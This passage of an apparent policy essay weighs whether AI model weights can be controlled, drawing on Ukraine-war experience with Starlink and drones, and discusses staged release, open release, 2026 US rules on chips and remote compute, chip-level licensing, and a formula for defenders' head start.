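The war was an unusually hard test of controls on civilian technology. A control that survived it would probably survive in peacetime, and one that failed may still be worth having against less determined people. But some of the same failures also happened elsewhere. Righetti and Boulanin note that well before 2022 the Islamic State combined commercial drones with open-source software, partly to counter no-fly zones. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, until the US Justice Department shut it down.

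These cases are evidence about controlling products and parts, but they do not support the claim that control over a service can hold. That claim still depends heavily on the SpaceX case, so using the Ukrainian record to argue that hosted AI models are controllable relies on the weakest part of that record.

### Withholding or staging the most capable models

One response is to publish weights only when the risk is low enough. Tse and colleagues recommend full release if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that others have altered to remove refusals or retrained to cause harm. If the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, they recommend that the developer release the model in stages, give access to vetted researchers and auditors, or offer hosted access while it decides. Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models, helped write this framework, so the framework can't easily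 be dismissed as an attack by competitors. *Beyond the Binary* likewise proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety.

Anthropic's position overlaps with this. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, rejected such bans in *Our position on open-weights models* and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The company does want mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, thinks its proposals amount to a ban on open weights. Whether they do depends on the test. If examiners first remove the safeguards that users could remove, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, an open-weight model can fail where an equally capable hosted one passes, because the host can keep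 its safeguards in place. Such a test would be reasonable, since it reflects what each kind of user could do, but it would also favour companies that sell hosted models, including Anthropic.

The best evidence for waiting to release a model's weights is that nobody can take them back once they are published, and that early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start. But one developer can't make the others wait, just as DJI couldn't stop resellers from supplying its drones to Russia after it ended its own sales there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses judging a release by its marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the risk from existing models and technologies. By that standard, each release by a rival makes the next one easier to justify.

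Withholding weights also concentrates power in whoever runs the service. If the best models existed only on a few companies' servers, their customers, including hospitals and governments with no part in any war, could lose them as suddenly as Ukraine lost full-speed Starshield. Commey recognises that controlled access can cause losses through political capture or the failure of a provider, but sets them at zero in the baseline calculation. Ukraine's experience suggests that zero is too low. An army that loses a hosted model can switch to an open-weight one today, but only because developers have continued to publish them.

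Competition among hosts in several countries would reduce this danger, but it would also weaken control, because customers could go to another host if one refused them.

### Continuing to release

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access to weights pushes people towards options with less oversight, such as unauthorised tools, foreign cloud services and developers outside Western rules. In Gomes's account, export controls work reasonably well on physical goods that inspectors can trace, but the US attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s failed because anyone could copy the code. Gomes concludes that weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", the machines that enrich uranium.

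This is right about copying, but it fits the largest models less well, because an encryption program ran on ordinary computers and Kimi K3 does not. An encryption program also stayed useful for years, whereas armies will want next year's model as well, so a government can still affect what they get through the developers. Gomes accepts that licences, export controls and limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but wants to move control to the chips.

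The evidence that restriction pushes use elsewhere is weaker than the battlefield comparison. Gomes relies partly on chip smuggling and partly on a 2025 survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using public AI services their employers had banned. Neither hardware smuggling nor the breaking of workplace bans shows what people would do if developers stopped publishing weights.

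The fairness argument is stronger. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI needs. A country without these chips can download a smaller model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to its own language. Without open weights, its main alternative is to send its data to a foreign provider.

Others reach the same policy by different routes. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and wants the US government to make developing safer open models a national priority. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, thinks the real danger is the leading laboratories' own research, because nobody can use today's open models to build ever more powerful AI without enormous computing power. danielms discloses working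 for a company that serves open-weight models.

Russia's loss of Starlink fits poorly with the claim about displacement. Displacement made the users weaker and easier to detect, because the substitutes worked worse and the big Gazprom dishes revealed command posts. A displaced AI user would be harder to detect, since a private server needs no visible dish. Later events fit Gomes's claim better, because the cut-off also gave Russia a reason to turn to its own Rassvet satellites, which no foreign company can switch off.

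### Controlling chips and computing services

Governments can restrict chips, which cannot be copied freely as model files can. US rules already limited shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called such renting a path of least resistance. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. Yu (2026) notes in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that Kimi K3 came close to the leading American systems despite Moonshot's comparatively limited computing power. Either Moonshot had more chips than it was supposed to, or chip limits restrain developers less than supporters of the limits hope.

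On 19 November 2026 a new US rule took effect that targets rented computing. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it, said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains how it works:

- Suppliers anywhere need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies with a parent there.
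- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined speed. Data centres that pool their computing count as one.
- The rule follows the chips after export, so an operator that later takes on Chinese customers above the threshold also needs a licence.
- Advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil need a licence unless the buyer is American.
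- Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

The rule also abolished an export category for AI model weights, which was part of a Biden-era regulation that the government had stopped enforcing in May 2025. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, Garcia Herrero (2026) considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

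It is too early to say whether the rule works, but the rental market reacted within days. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, reports that data centres in Asia were trying to sell computing power meant for Chinese customers to buyers in the United States. The hourly rent for a B300, Nvidia's top processor, fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. However, the first price dates from nearly three weeks before the rule, and both come from a start-up building a market for computing power. In Shenzhen, a B300 server cost up to $3.4 million on the grey market, so the chips were still available in China to buyers who could pay. Malaysia advised its data centres not to serve seven companies on US blacklists, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

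Reuters' sources, cited in The Business Times, expect a larger effect on the models themselves. They say that Moonshot, which usually puts out a major release every six months, would need a year or longer if it lost all access to overseas computing. GLM-5.5 could slip into 2027. If each new release started 64 days behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, the open-weight lag would average about five months on a six-month cycle and about eight on a one-year cycle. Releases from other developers and better engineering would reduce the difference. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models three or four times as large.

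The rule puts data-centre operators in a position like SpaceX's, able to cut off a customer at once. Like the whitelist, it depends on the operator knowing who the customer really is. Russian handlers paid Ukrainians to register terminals, and a Chinese developer could try to rent computing power through a company with no visible Chinese parent. Bondar's count of American components in Russian drones after years of sanctions is a more serious warning. A small Nvidia module on a drone is far below the rule's threshold, and the rule can't affect weights that an army has already installed.

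Gomes would go further and build control into the chips themselves. The chips would log large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines and check in at intervals. Chips in offline computers could run on a licence and slow down when it expires. DJI's yearly certificates for AeroScope receivers worked in a similar way, but portable receivers needed no certificate, which left a loophole. Older chips would leave a similar loophole for years. The ability to slow chips remotely would also give a government the kind of power Ukraine encountered in the Starshield speed cap. Gomes acknowledges this and proposes that no single government or company should be able to use such a switch alone.

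### Investing in defences

The remaining option is to assume that capabilities will spread and to prepare for them. Helen Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer leads to this option, and Commey comes closest to making a detailed case for it, though without advocating one policy for every model. Commey stresses that a large, scattered population of defenders does more than many copies of one security team, because independent maintainers look after different software in different languages and jurisdictions. Commey also recommends that developers estimate, before a release, how soon each group would find an adequate substitute, how fast the chosen defenders could deploy protection, and how many defenders early access would reach.

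Speed matters most in this calculation, as the formula behind Commey's success rates for early access makes clear. Let defenders finish at a rate of μ per year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ, and let the head start last τ years. On Commey's assumptions, the chance of success is

μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

At Commey's illustrative rates (μ = 2.4 and λ = 0.95), extending a six-month head start indefinitely raises defenders' chance of finishing first only from 58 to 72 per cent, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute. Halving the time defenders need while keeping the six-month head start raises it to 79 per cent, more than any extra withholding could.

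Jamming in Ukraine gives some reason for caution, because new control software made it less effective within about a year. A defence against AI-assisted attacks may last no longer, and a hospital has no workshop of engineers to rebuild it. Defenders can also depend on systems that someone else controls, as Ukraine did both for its fast interceptors and for stopping Starlink-guided Molniyas.
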